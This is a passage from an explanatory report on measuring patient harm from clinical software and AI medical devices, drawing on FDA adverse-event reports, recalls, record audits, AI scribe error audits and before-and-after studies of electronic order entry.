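Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices and found 489 reports, which concerned 36 of the devices. Of these reports, 458 were of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. Their total falls between those of the Australian team and Babic's group, but the three studies counted different things.

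| Study | AI devices considered | Devices with MAUDE reports | Reports | Data up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian team | 508 | 25 | 266 | October 2021 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 36 | 489 | November 2024 |
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | Not given | 943 | 2023 |

Some of the increase arose because more devices were on the market each year and reports had more time to accumulate. The choice of devices matters at least as much. The Australian team excluded products whose use of machine learning they could not confirm, as well as blood glucose meters that only supply readings to other software. A glucose monitor accounted for 275 of the reports in Babic's set. The mammography device that dominates the Australian set is not among the devices with many reports in Babic's, which includes only devices cleared through the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer shows that a product is equivalent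 to one already on the market.

The researchers also matched reports to devices differently. Lin and colleagues used the FDA's authorisation numbers. The Australian team found that few reports were linked to those numbers, so they also searched by manufacturer and product name. Name searches find more reports, but some are about the wrong product. Results can differ even for one type of device. The Australian team had two reports about software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries, while Babic's group had 101.

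These totals, like the counts of staff reports, do not give a rate of harm. The number of devices is also growing quickly. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 AI devices with FDA authorisation by December 2025, nearly twice as many as Lin and colleagues examined.

### Errors that show up only across many patients

The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure of the device to perform as intended. This definition works well for a scanner arm that moves on its own, but badly for software that estimates probabilities. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, when the patient turns out not to have it. The device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five patients with that score should be free of the disease.

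Now suppose the device gives each of 100 patients the same 80% chance of having the disease, and only 30 have it. If the device were accurate, about 80 would have it, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about eight. The device is clearly wrong, but no single patient's case proves it, so a doctor who sees a few of these patients would have no obvious event to report.

Changes over time cause similar trouble. The patients a device sees can be described by two things: how common each combination of features (age, symptoms, test results) is, and how likely the disease is for a patient with those features. In symbols:

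P(features, disease) = P(features) × P(disease | features)

Researchers call a change in the mix of patients covariate shift. For example, a device developed with obese younger men may perform worse when doctors use it for older men who are not obese. Concept drift occurs when the same features come to indicate a different chance of disease. In both cases the software stays the same, and its performance may decline too gradually for anyone to identify the day it failed.

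The Australian team cites the case of a sepsis prediction program whose alerts more than doubled in the weeks after US hospitals admitted their first COVID-19 patients. The program did not reliably distinguish bacterial sepsis from COVID-19, so its alerts became less useful.

Incident reports can also miss bias. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so flags more harmless moles on pale patients. Two patients with medically similar moles could therefore get different results. A report about one of them would describe a false alarm, which happens with every screening test. Someone would have to compare similar patients, or error rates across groups, to detect the bias.

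MAUDE's forms have no place for any of this. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on how their devices perform and on changes in where and for whom they are used. But manufacturers would need to know what happened to the patients, and that information is usually in hospital records. The researchers also accept that a manufacturer may not notice when the mix of patients changes.

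The reports are also likely to miss programs that doctors ignore because they find them useless. Doctors are unlikely to report such a program, and since nobody has been hurt, the manufacturer may have nothing to file.

### What recalls add

A recall is firmer evidence of a fault than a report, because it means the product needed correcting or removing. Lin and colleagues found 113 recalls of 40 AI devices, with one device accounting for 27 of them. Software issues caused 85 of the recalls (75%). One program could show another patient's scan when a doctor was comparing images, and another could flip an image left to right. These faults are much closer to what people fear from clinical software than the broken scanner parts common in the Australian team's reports.

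The American Hospital Association article *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a later count of 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, the June 2026 study that sorted MAUDE reports by international problem codes, also looked for features that predict a recall. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation. The researchers also collected manufacturers' safety notices from the regulators of 18 European countries. After removing irrelevant notices and duplicates, they had 179 notices concerning 39 devices.

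They estimated a hazard ratio for each feature, which compares the chance of recall at any given time for devices with and without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The main results were:

| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% interval | Does the interval include 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 | No |
| European safety notice only | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 | No |
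| Reported problem with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 | Yes |
| Report with too little information | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 | Yes |
| Both a safety notice and a MAUDE report | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 | Yes |
| Not eligible for third-party review | 1.67 | 0.86 to 5.05 | Yes |
| Radiology device | 1.52 | 0.84 to 5.20 | Yes |
| Missing information about a clinical study | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 | Yes |
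| Reported labelling problem | 0.55 | 0.06 to 1.37 | Yes |
| Not eligible for summary malfunction reports | 0.48 | 0.13 to 1.09 | Yes |
| Reported temperature problem | 0.45 | 0.03 to 1.26 | Yes |

Only the first two intervals exclude 1, the ratio that means no effect. The researchers still count all eleven as associations, because they required only an 80% probability that a ratio lay on one side of 1. An interval that excludes 1 corresponds to a probability of at least 97.5%.

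This matters for the study's main finding that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Manufacturers recalled 7.2% of the devices with missing information and 7.8% of those with no clinical study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank after adjustment for other features. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 5.40% with the information missing, 4.91% without a study and 3.69% with one, and the intervals overlapped heavily. Clinical testing may well prevent recalls, but 43 recalled devices are too few to show it.

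European safety notices are also strongly linked to recalls, but a notice may be part of a recall rather than an early warning of it. Manufacturers that recall a product often issue a safety notice about the same fault, and the analysis does not appear to separate notices issued before a recall from those issued after. The researchers describe reports of use problems as the most common trigger for recalls, but their data show only that 12 of the recalled devices had such a report at some point, not that the report led to the recall.

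Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had neither a matching MAUDE report nor a matching safety notice, so someone who relied on these two sources would have had no sign of trouble with them. Some matches may have been missed because product names differed.

### Events missing from the count

A single record in MAUDE may represent many events because the FDA allows manufacturers to group some malfunctions in a summary report. In the recall study, 552 of the 903 AI devices were eligible for summary reporting.

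Under an older summary reporting programme, manufacturers could send the FDA quarterly spreadsheets in place of individual reports, and the public could not see them. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that companies had reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. The FDA ended the programme in 2019.

A study published in The BMJ in November 2026 found that summary reporting had continued under exemptions the FDA never made public. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports the study's main results, which cover medical devices in general. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer identified no device or use problem, and in 38% it selected "insufficient information" for the device problem. Some manufacturers had also marked a report as describing one event when it covered several, which left nearly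 12,000 events uncounted. Kenner does not say how many of these events involved software. If a manufacturer made the same mistake in a report on an AI device, researchers who count records would have counted its events as one.

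## What record reviews, surveys and note audits find that reports miss

Incident databases contain only the cases that somebody noticed and reported. To estimate how many are missing, researchers have to find harm another way, usually by reading patients' records, and then check whether each case was reported.

### How much harm reaches a report

Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, checked whether adverse events found in records at 14 Dutch hospitals had been reported. Nurses screened 5,375 records for 18 warning signs, such as an unexpected death or an unplanned return to the operating room, and doctors read the records that contained one. They identified 498 adverse events. Staff had filed incident reports about 10 of these (2.0%), and patients' complaints and legal claims brought the total to 18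 (3.6%). A 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in the *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, put the share of adverse events that voluntary reporting finds at about 4%.

The researchers had 5,592 usable incident reports from the Dutch staff for the same year, but few concerned the injuries that the doctors found. Of the 498 adverse events, 70 involved a patient who was the subject of a report, complaint or claim, and in 52 of those cases that filing was about something else. Staff often report departures from procedure, many of which probably injure nobody, while doctors reviewing records look for injuries. The researchers could not match anonymous reports, so the true share of adverse events that were reported may be a little higher.

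American estimates are higher. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has twice examined how much harm hospitals record among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that incident reports captured 14% of the harm to patients discharged in October 2008. The follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, covered patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%) and missed 49%, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured the rest.

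The later review's figure of 35% counts events captured by any surveillance system a hospital had, and most of these were found through reviews of medical records or real-time monitoring of patients. The rise from 14% therefore does not show that staff have become more willing to report. Hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm, so it is unsafe to assume that the missed events were minor.

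Hospitals did not always learn from the events they captured. The inspector general had enough information about 48 of the 94 captured events to see what the hospital did next. Of those 48, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 to an outside body, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five of those.

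### Unnoticed, unrecognised or unfiled

These reviews cover all kinds of harm. A case involving a computer can be missed because nobody notices the injury, because nobody recognises the computer's part in it, or because nobody files a report. Each failure needs a different remedy, so it helps to know how many missed cases each one accounts for.

Two Australian studies of medication errors looked for evidence that staff had detected each prescribing error, then for an incident report about it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney hospitals for *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015). Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues audited 7,785 at two children's hospitals for *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (2024).

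| Prescribing errors found at audit | Number | Staff noticed | Staff reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically important errors, Westbrook and colleagues | 539 | 118 (22%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Potentially serious errors, Li and colleagues | 2,224 | 580 (26%) | 25 (1.1%) |
| Errors that harmed a child, Li and colleagues | 40 | 7 (18%) | 4 (10%) |

Staff at the children's hospitals noticed about a quarter of the potentially serious errors but reported only about one in 23 of those they noticed. A pharmacist who spots a wrong dose and has it changed may feel that the matter is closed. Of the 40 errors that harmed a child, staff noticed seven and reported four. The sample is small, but it suggests that urging people to file more reports would do little about the errors that matter most. Researchers at the same hospitals also watched nurses give medicines and saw 144 errors that harmed a child, none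 of which had an incident report.

Hospitals' own explanations support this. In the inspector general's first review, 61% of harm events went unreported because staff did not see them as reportable, and 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but did not this time. In the second, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, and hospitals admitted that they should have captured 8%. The hospitals gave these explanations about five years after the patients went home, so some may be guesses. But a failed decision aid could easily cause harm that looks like illness. For example, if the alert for a yearly thyroid test never appears and the patient's thyroid later fails, the harm looks to the doctor like an ordinary thyroid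 disorder.

Reading the chart is usually not enough to tell whether software contributed to an error. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) examined 1,315 prescribing errors that could have caused at least moderate harm, found among 35,322 orders at an Australian children's hospital. Two pharmacists re-entered the orders in a test copy of the ordering software to see how each mistake could have arisen. They concluded that the design or workings of the software had very probably contributed to 428 of the errors (32.5%).

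Without the test copy, many of these errors would look like ordinary carelessness. One prescriber picked a ready-made order for an intravenous anti-sickness drug and changed the route to oral, but the instruction to infuse it over 15 minutes stayed in the comments. Other prescribers meant to order medicines for a patient to take home but created orders for the ward instead.

In Raban's study, the errors with the greatest potential for harm were the most likely to involve the software. Pharmacists attributed to it 27% of the errors with moderate potential harm, compared with 64% (119 of 185) of those with major or serious potential harm. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* found a similar overall share at two other hospitals, where 358 of 1,029 prescribing errors (34.8%) were related to the system, but only 3% of those were serious.

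The two pharmacists who read American medication error reports judged that order entry had helped to cause 7% of the errors, well below the Australian figure of a third. Poor recognition cannot explain the whole gap, because the American reports also covered mistakes in giving and dispensing drugs, and the Australian definition included new ways of working that the software imposed. But the pharmacists could not replay the orders, so they may have missed some cases.

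Surveys can find incidents that staff noticed and blamed on the computer but never filed. Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, asked Swiss doctors whether anything had put a patient at risk in the previous four weeks while they were using their record system. Of the 1,933 who completed the survey, 398 said yes. Of those, 49.7% had not reported the incident through the incident reporting system or to the IT department or vendor, and 17.6% had told nobody. One wrote that at their hospital "a culture of silence prevents any criticism" of the record system, and another had filed a report but heard nothing back.

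Fewer than one in ten of the invited doctors took part, and those with a bad experience may have been keener to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to how common such incidents are. It is more useful for showing which ones go unreported. Doctors formally reported 70.5% of reliability incidents (crashes, outages and slowdowns), but only 36.9% of mix-ups between patients and 29.7% of usability incidents, such as problems with confusing screens. They described 84 usability incidents and 61 reliability incidents, but at those rates they would have formally reported about 25 and 43 respectively. Anyone who studied only the formal reports would conclude that reliability was the bigger problem. The same bias could explain part of the high share of technical problems in the English and Welsh collections.

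### Two hospitals with equal harm

These losses can distort a comparison between hospitals, as an example with invented figures shows. Hospital X and Hospital Y each have 200 injuries a year in which a computer played a part. Staff at Hospital X are better at noticing injuries, recognizing the computer's role and filing reports.

| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries involving a computer | 200 | 200 |
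| Share that staff notice | 50% | 25% |
| Share of those in which they recognise the computer's part | 40% | 20% |
| Share of those they report | 50% | 20% |
| Reports of computer-related injury | 20 | 2 |

For Hospital X, the calculation is 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 injured patients. It has ten times as many reports as Hospital Y but the same number of injured patients. The hospitals differ by at most two and a half times on any one factor, but these differences multiply to a factor of ten.

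Now suppose that Hospital Y trains its staff to look for the computer's part in injuries and puts a reporting button inside the record system, as Schwappach and colleagues recommend. Staff now recognise the computer's part in 40% of the injuries they notice and report 60% of those. Over the same year the hospital fixes some faults, and injuries fall from 200 to 150. The hospital then receives 150 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9 reports. Reports have more than quadrupled while injuries have fallen by a quarter, and a board that watched only the reports would think the new software settings had made things worse.

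In Sydney, for example, the hospital with more incident reports had the lower rate of medication errors at audit, and Westbrook and colleagues concluded that nobody should use report counts to compare hospitals. A rise in reports can still mean more harm. To find out whether it does, a hospital needs a measure that does not depend on people's willingness to report, such as the same audit repeated on the same wards. Raban's team did this at three points after the children's hospital introduced electronic ordering. They found 1.49 technology-related errors per 100 orders in the first weeks, 0.87 after a year and 1.11 after four years. The last figure was not reliably different from the first, so familiarity with the system had not eliminated these errors.

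### Searching reports and records by machine

Audits on this scale are expensive, and reading incident reports by hand is also hard. England's health service alone received 492,526 of them between April and June 2015, so researchers have tried to automate the search with text classifiers. Experts label a set of reports, and the program learns which words go with each label, then sorts unread reports.

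Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2017), in *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*, tested classifiers on Australian reports in realistic proportions. The program found 83% to 84% of the incidents that posed an extreme risk (its recall), but only 7% to 11% of the reports it flagged as extreme risk were genuine cases (its precision). A safety officer would have to read between 9 and 15 flagged reports for each genuine one, and would still miss about one extreme-risk incident in six.

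Reports about machine-learning devices are even rarer, at about 0.005% of those in MAUDE. In *Automating the Identification of Safety Events Involving Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, Wang, Lyell and colleagues trained four classifiers to find them. The one that combined the report's text with the device's brand and type did best on test data from the same period, where it found 94% of the relevant reports with no false alarms. But it flagged 7,707 of 895,627 new events, when about 45 would be expected at the 0.005% rate. It had probably learned details specific to the 207 examples used in training.

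The other three classifiers used less information and did much better on the new events. Together they flagged 52, of which 40 were genuine. Two of them raised no false alarms, but they had been given the brand or type of each device and found only devices that were already known. The third, which relied on the report's text, was the only one to find a device that was not already known, and it produced all 12 false alarms. Nobody read the hundreds of thousands of events that the classifiers did not flag, so the number they missed is unknown.

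Language models may need fewer labelled examples. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (2026), a model classified 192 of 200 Swedish incident reports the same way pharmacists did, as describing a medication error or not. It chose the right subcategory 76.5% of the time. But medication errors are common, which makes them easier to find than computer faults. Labelling the penicillin report "medication" would count as correct under this test, even though the label leaves out the computer's part.

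Other tools search patients' records directly, so they do not depend on anyone filing a report. Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, looked for mistakes with adrenaline in 300 ambulance charts of children whose hearts had stopped. Doctors had found overdoses in 34 of them. A language model alone flagged 60 charts for overdose, 32 of them correctly (53%). The team then limited the model to extracting facts such as the child's weight and the dose given, and used ordinary code to compare the dose with the guideline. This version flagged 35 charts, 31 of them correctly (89%), and missed three overdoses. It took under a minute per chart, while expert reviewers needed more than ten minutes.

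The improvement is large, but overdoses were unusually common in this sample. The tool raised four false alarms among the 266 charts without an overdose, a rate of 1.5%. Suppose instead that only one chart in 1,000 contained an overdose and that the tool performed just as well. In 100,000 charts it would find 91 of the 100 overdoses and raise about 1,500 false alarms, so its precision would be:

91 ÷ (91 + 1,502) ≈ 6%

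When an event is rare, even a low rate of false alarms across a very large number of harmless cases produces far more false flags than real ones. The staff who check the flags could then develop alert fatigue too.

A search with fixed rules can also find only errors that somebody has already thought of. In principle, a hospital could have a model read its scanned letters and flag any allergy missing from the allergy list. That would find the invented hospital's forty charts before anyone was hurt, but only because the fault is already known.

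### AI scribes and chatbots

Even incident reports are scarce for AI tools, the newest of these systems. ECRI says that no central mechanism in health care tracks how often AI tools produce wrong or misleading output, or how often that output reaches a patient. It has opened its own reporting network to such errors. It also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. AI scribes were the tools encountered most often (37%).

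The third who were unsure may be the most informative result. If all of them had met a wrong output, the share of respondents who had done so would be 66% instead of 31%. Safety leaders tend to hear of an error only when a clinician mentions it, so the survey has some of the same under-reporting as incident databases. The 9% is a share of respondents and does not measure how many patients or outputs were involved. A small survey of people with a professional interest in safety also cannot represent hospitals in general.

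ECRI ranked the misuse of chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026, ahead of sudden loss of access to electronic systems. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes a test in which staff asked a chatbot whether they could place an electrosurgical return electrode, which carries current away from the patient during an operation, over the shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which would have risked burns. ECRI chooses its topics by judgement, drawing on investigations, reporting databases and its own tests, so the ranking does not mean that chatbots injure more patients than anything else on the list. Such injuries would be hard to count because a patient who follows bad advice at home has no incident form to fill in, and a doctor who consults a chatbot on a phone may leave no record of it in the chart.

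AI scribes produce drafts that someone can check. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They looked for four types of error and rated the harm each could do if uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

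| Type of error | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Something important left out | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Something invented that nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something discussed but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About a third of the drafts (32%) had at least one error rated 1 or higher, and 19 (5.3%) had one rated 4 or 5. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another listed diabetes among the patient's conditions, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Less serious errors included recording a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. If the sample was typical, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with a potentially serious error in two months.

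The number of those errors that remained in the signed notes is unknown. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unchanged, but an unchanged note may have been accurate, and an edited one may still contain a mistake. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because a doctor can see an invented diagnosis on the screen but has to remember a missing symptom.

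The doctors in the audit judged notes of their own consultations, usually a few hours later, so they could flag an omission only if they remembered what was missing. They were volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested. The true error rate could therefore be higher than they found, though a different scribe or a later version of this one might do better.

A pilot in Hawaii had similar results with another group of volunteers. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, collected clinicians' ratings of 494 notes written between December 2024 and February 2025. The clinicians gave 86.6% of the notes one of the top two scores for accuracy and 82.5% for thoroughness. They gave 23 notes (4.7%) one of the bottom two scores for accuracy, and they signed 21.1% of all notes without edits. The two pilots used different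 scales, so their error rates are not directly comparable. Omissions were the most common type of error at Davis, and the clinicians in Hawaii rated thoroughness slightly lower than accuracy. Both pilots relied on clinicians to check their own notes. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future audits have several reviewers compare each draft with a transcript of the consultation, which would catch missing details that the doctor has forgotten.

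## What experiments and before-and-after studies show

The nurse's report can't show whether the patient would have been safer in a hospital that used paper. A doctor with a paper chart might have read the family doctor's letter, or missed it at the back of the folder. Incident reports describe what went wrong with the computer in place. They don't include the errors it prevented or show which of the remaining errors would have happened anyway. To find out, researchers have to compare patients treated with and without the system.

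In a randomised trial, the system is assigned at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Such a trial is hard to arrange when a whole hospital switches on the software in the same week. Most researchers who study order entry have therefore compared one hospital before and after it installed the system.

### Order entry and medication errors

The fall in serious medication errors that the Institute of Medicine cited in 2000 came from a before-and-after study at Brigham and Women's Hospital. In *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998) counted errors on six wards for six months, and then for nine months after doctors had started to enter orders on screen. They counted only errors that reached a patient and caused, or could have caused, an injury.

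| Events per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable injuries from drugs | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% (P = 0.37) |
| Errors that could have injured a patient but did not | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% (P = 0.002) |
| Both together | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% (P = 0.01) |

The drop in injuries accounts for 14% of the total fall in events (0.81 of about 5.8). The P value of 0.37 means that if order entry had no effect on injuries, about 37% of such studies would still show a difference at least this large. The study is good evidence that order entry prevents errors but weak evidence that it prevents injuries. There may have been too few injuries to show a real benefit.

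The study also had a randomised part, which tested a programme that changed the role of pharmacists, not order entry itself. All the wards got order entry, and adding the programme in half of them brought no additional benefit.

Bates's 55% is a figure for errors, but people often quote it as if it measured injuries. The Leapfrog Group, which presses American hospitals to improve safety on behalf of the employers who pay for much of the care, writes in *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* that order entry can reduce harm from prescribers' errors by as much as 55%, which is probably Bates's figure. A later study of children in hospital, summarised by AHRQ, found a similar pattern. Serious errors that reached the patient became less common, but injuries from drugs did not fall overall. Dosing errors, the most common drug error in children,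 did not fall either, although the software had features designed to prevent them.

Koppel and colleagues (2005), in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, studied what new errors an order-entry system introduced at a teaching hospital. They surveyed 261 junior doctors, about 88% of those who used the system, held five focus groups and 32 interviews, and followed doctors and nurses at work. They identified 22 ways in which the system made errors more likely. For example, it spread a patient's medicines over several screens, so a doctor could not see them all together. Some doctors also mistook a display of the pharmacy's stock for dosing guidance. If the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets, a doctor might assume that 10 mg was the usual dose.

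About three quarters of the junior doctors reported seeing each of these risks, which the researchers took to mean that the risks arose weekly or more often. These were risks of error, not injuries, and the study did not count the errors the old paper system had produced. Critics quoted by American Medical News (2005) objected that the study covered one hospital, which no longer used the system, and that the software dated from the late 1960s. They were right that the list of 22 risks should not be applied to every product, but many of the risks also appear in later incident reports, including duplicate doses and orders that come out wrong because the screen allows only certain formats.

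Bates's and Koppel's findings are compatible, because a system can remove many errors caused by bad handwriting and missing doses while creating a smaller number of new ones. Neither study could determine whether fewer patients died.

### Three children's hospitals

*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reported a higher death rate among children transferred from other hospitals to the researchers' children's hospital in Pittsburgh after it introduced a commercial order entry system. The researchers had expected order entry to save lives. The hospital introduced the system throughout the building in six days. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 transferred children died, compared with 36 of 548 in the five months after it. At the earlier death rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died. After the researchers adjusted for other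 factors that affect survival, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

Two later studies pointed the other way.

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Han and colleagues | Del Beccaro and colleagues | Longhurst and colleagues |
| Patients | Children transferred from other hospitals | All children in intensive care | Nearly all of the hospital's inpatients |
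| Time after order entry | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Deaths | Rose from 2.80% to 6.57% | Fell from 4.22% to 3.46% | Adjusted rate fell by 20% |
| Could chance explain it? | Very unlikely | Yes | Unlikely, but the estimate is imprecise |

The Seattle study matters most for judging the Pittsburgh one because it also reported deaths among transferred children. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) reported that the death rate among these 284 children went from 9.6% to 6.29%. Those percentages fit 12 deaths among 125 children before the change and 10 among 159 after it. A rough calculation from these counts gives an odds ratio of 0.63, with a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 1.5. Seattle had too few deaths to show that order entry helped or to rule out a modest increase in deaths, but the data make a threefold increase at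 that hospital very unlikely.

The same kind of software was followed by very different results, and the most convincing explanation is that Pittsburgh changed much more than its software. In a letter about the study, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) list the other changes. Staff could no longer send orders until a child had arrived and been registered. The hospital moved the supply of medicines from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, and doctors and nurses were further apart while orders were written.

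Each change could delay treatment for a child who arrived by ambulance in shock and needed it quickly. Previously, a doctor could order drugs before the ambulance arrived. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Computerized order entry system associated with increased pediatric mortality*, entering an order now took several minutes, compared with a few seconds by hand, and nurses no longer had medicines ready at the bedside. In *Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality*, Joseph Carcillo, one of Han's co-authors, said the technology was "not ready for prime time" until there was quality control over how hospitals introduce such programs.

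2 Minute Medicine notes that the same hospital had earlier reported fewer harmful drug events after it introduced order entry. Both results could be true, because someone who counts medication errors may find nothing wrong with an order for the correct drug, even if the drug arrives 15 minutes late. Han and colleagues therefore advised hospitals to monitor deaths as well as medication errors when they introduce these systems.

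Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) reports that the time between an urgent order for medicine and the first dose fell by 20%. Longhurst's team compared deaths at the hospital with the number expected from the records of 42 similar hospitals, and estimated that 36 fewer patients had died over 18 months. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the death rate ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the benefit could have been large or close to nothing.

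Longhurst did not attribute all 36 saved lives to the software. The hospital had also changed intensive care staffing, set up rapid response teams for patients who suddenly deteriorate, and started a training programme for new nurses. Rapid response teams are meant to prevent deaths, so the study can't separate their effect from the software's. Similarly, nobody can say how many of the extra deaths in Pittsburgh were due to the software and how many to the pharmacy or the registration rule.

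Seven specialists who compared the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies concluded that they were not contradictory but "almost non-comparable". Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) argue in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* that the result of introducing such software often depends more on the organisation than on the technology. This seems right about the three hospitals, but if every good result can be attributed to careful preparation and every bad one to a clumsy rollout, no before-and-after study could provide evidence against the software itself. To test this explanation, someone would have to define a careful rollout in advance and then see whether hospitals that follow the definition do better.

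### The limits of comparing before with after

Other things can change at a hospital in the same year as its software, including how ill its patients are. The five months of follow-up in Pittsburgh covered only part of the year, and some childhood illnesses are seasonal. Treatment also improves for reasons unrelated to computers, which tends to make any new system look good.

Raw death rates can be misleading in before-and-after studies. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* reports that deaths among critically ill adults in a hospital's intensive care unit fell from 23.4% to 20.8% after order entry was introduced. Adjusting for differences between the patients removed almost all of the apparent improvement, leaving an odds ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.3.

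Adjustment can account only for factors that researchers have measured. A better approach is to compare the change at one hospital with the change at similar hospitals over the same period. If deaths fall from 10 to 8 per 1,000 patients at a hospital that installs order entry, and from 10 to 9 at similar hospitals that don't, the best estimate is that the system prevented one death per 1,000 patients, not two. Longhurst's study partly did this by using 42 other hospitals for comparison, but it could not remove the effect of the rapid response teams that Stanford introduced along with the software. A hospital group could get a better estimate still by randomly choosing the order in which its hospitals adopt the system.

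*Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* also reports no change in deaths among critically ill patients at an academic emergency department, but the share who eventually went home fell slightly, from 66.8% to 64.3%. The drop could be a real harm not reflected in the death rate, or it could be chance, since researchers who examine several outcomes are more likely to find a difference in at least one.

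The same problem affects attempts to add up the literature. Kruse and Beane (2018), in *Health Information Technology Continues to Show Positive Effect on Medical Outcomes*, reviewed 37 studies and counted 30 as showing improvement. None showed harm. But one improved outcome was enough for a study to count. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes and the software affects none of them, the chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement is:

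1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

The review is also a poor guide to hospital software. Only two of its 37 studies were about electronic ordering and five were about decision aids, while many of the rest were about websites and telemedicine. Kruse and Beane acknowledge that journals may be less likely to publish negative results. It is hard to reconcile a literature that reports no harm with the Pittsburgh study and thousands of incident reports.

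### Dangerous orders for patients who do not exist

Hospitals can test part of their software without waiting for patients to be harmed. In the test run by the Leapfrog Group, staff create fictitious patients in the hospital's own record system, each with an age, diagnoses, allergies and blood results. A clinician then enters orders for these patients and writes down how the system responds. Most of the orders are dangerous, and almost all of them come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that the system warns about or blocks.

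To prevent hospitals from getting a perfect score by showing a warning for every order, the test includes harmless control orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings for them. Leapfrog also limits the test to six hours.

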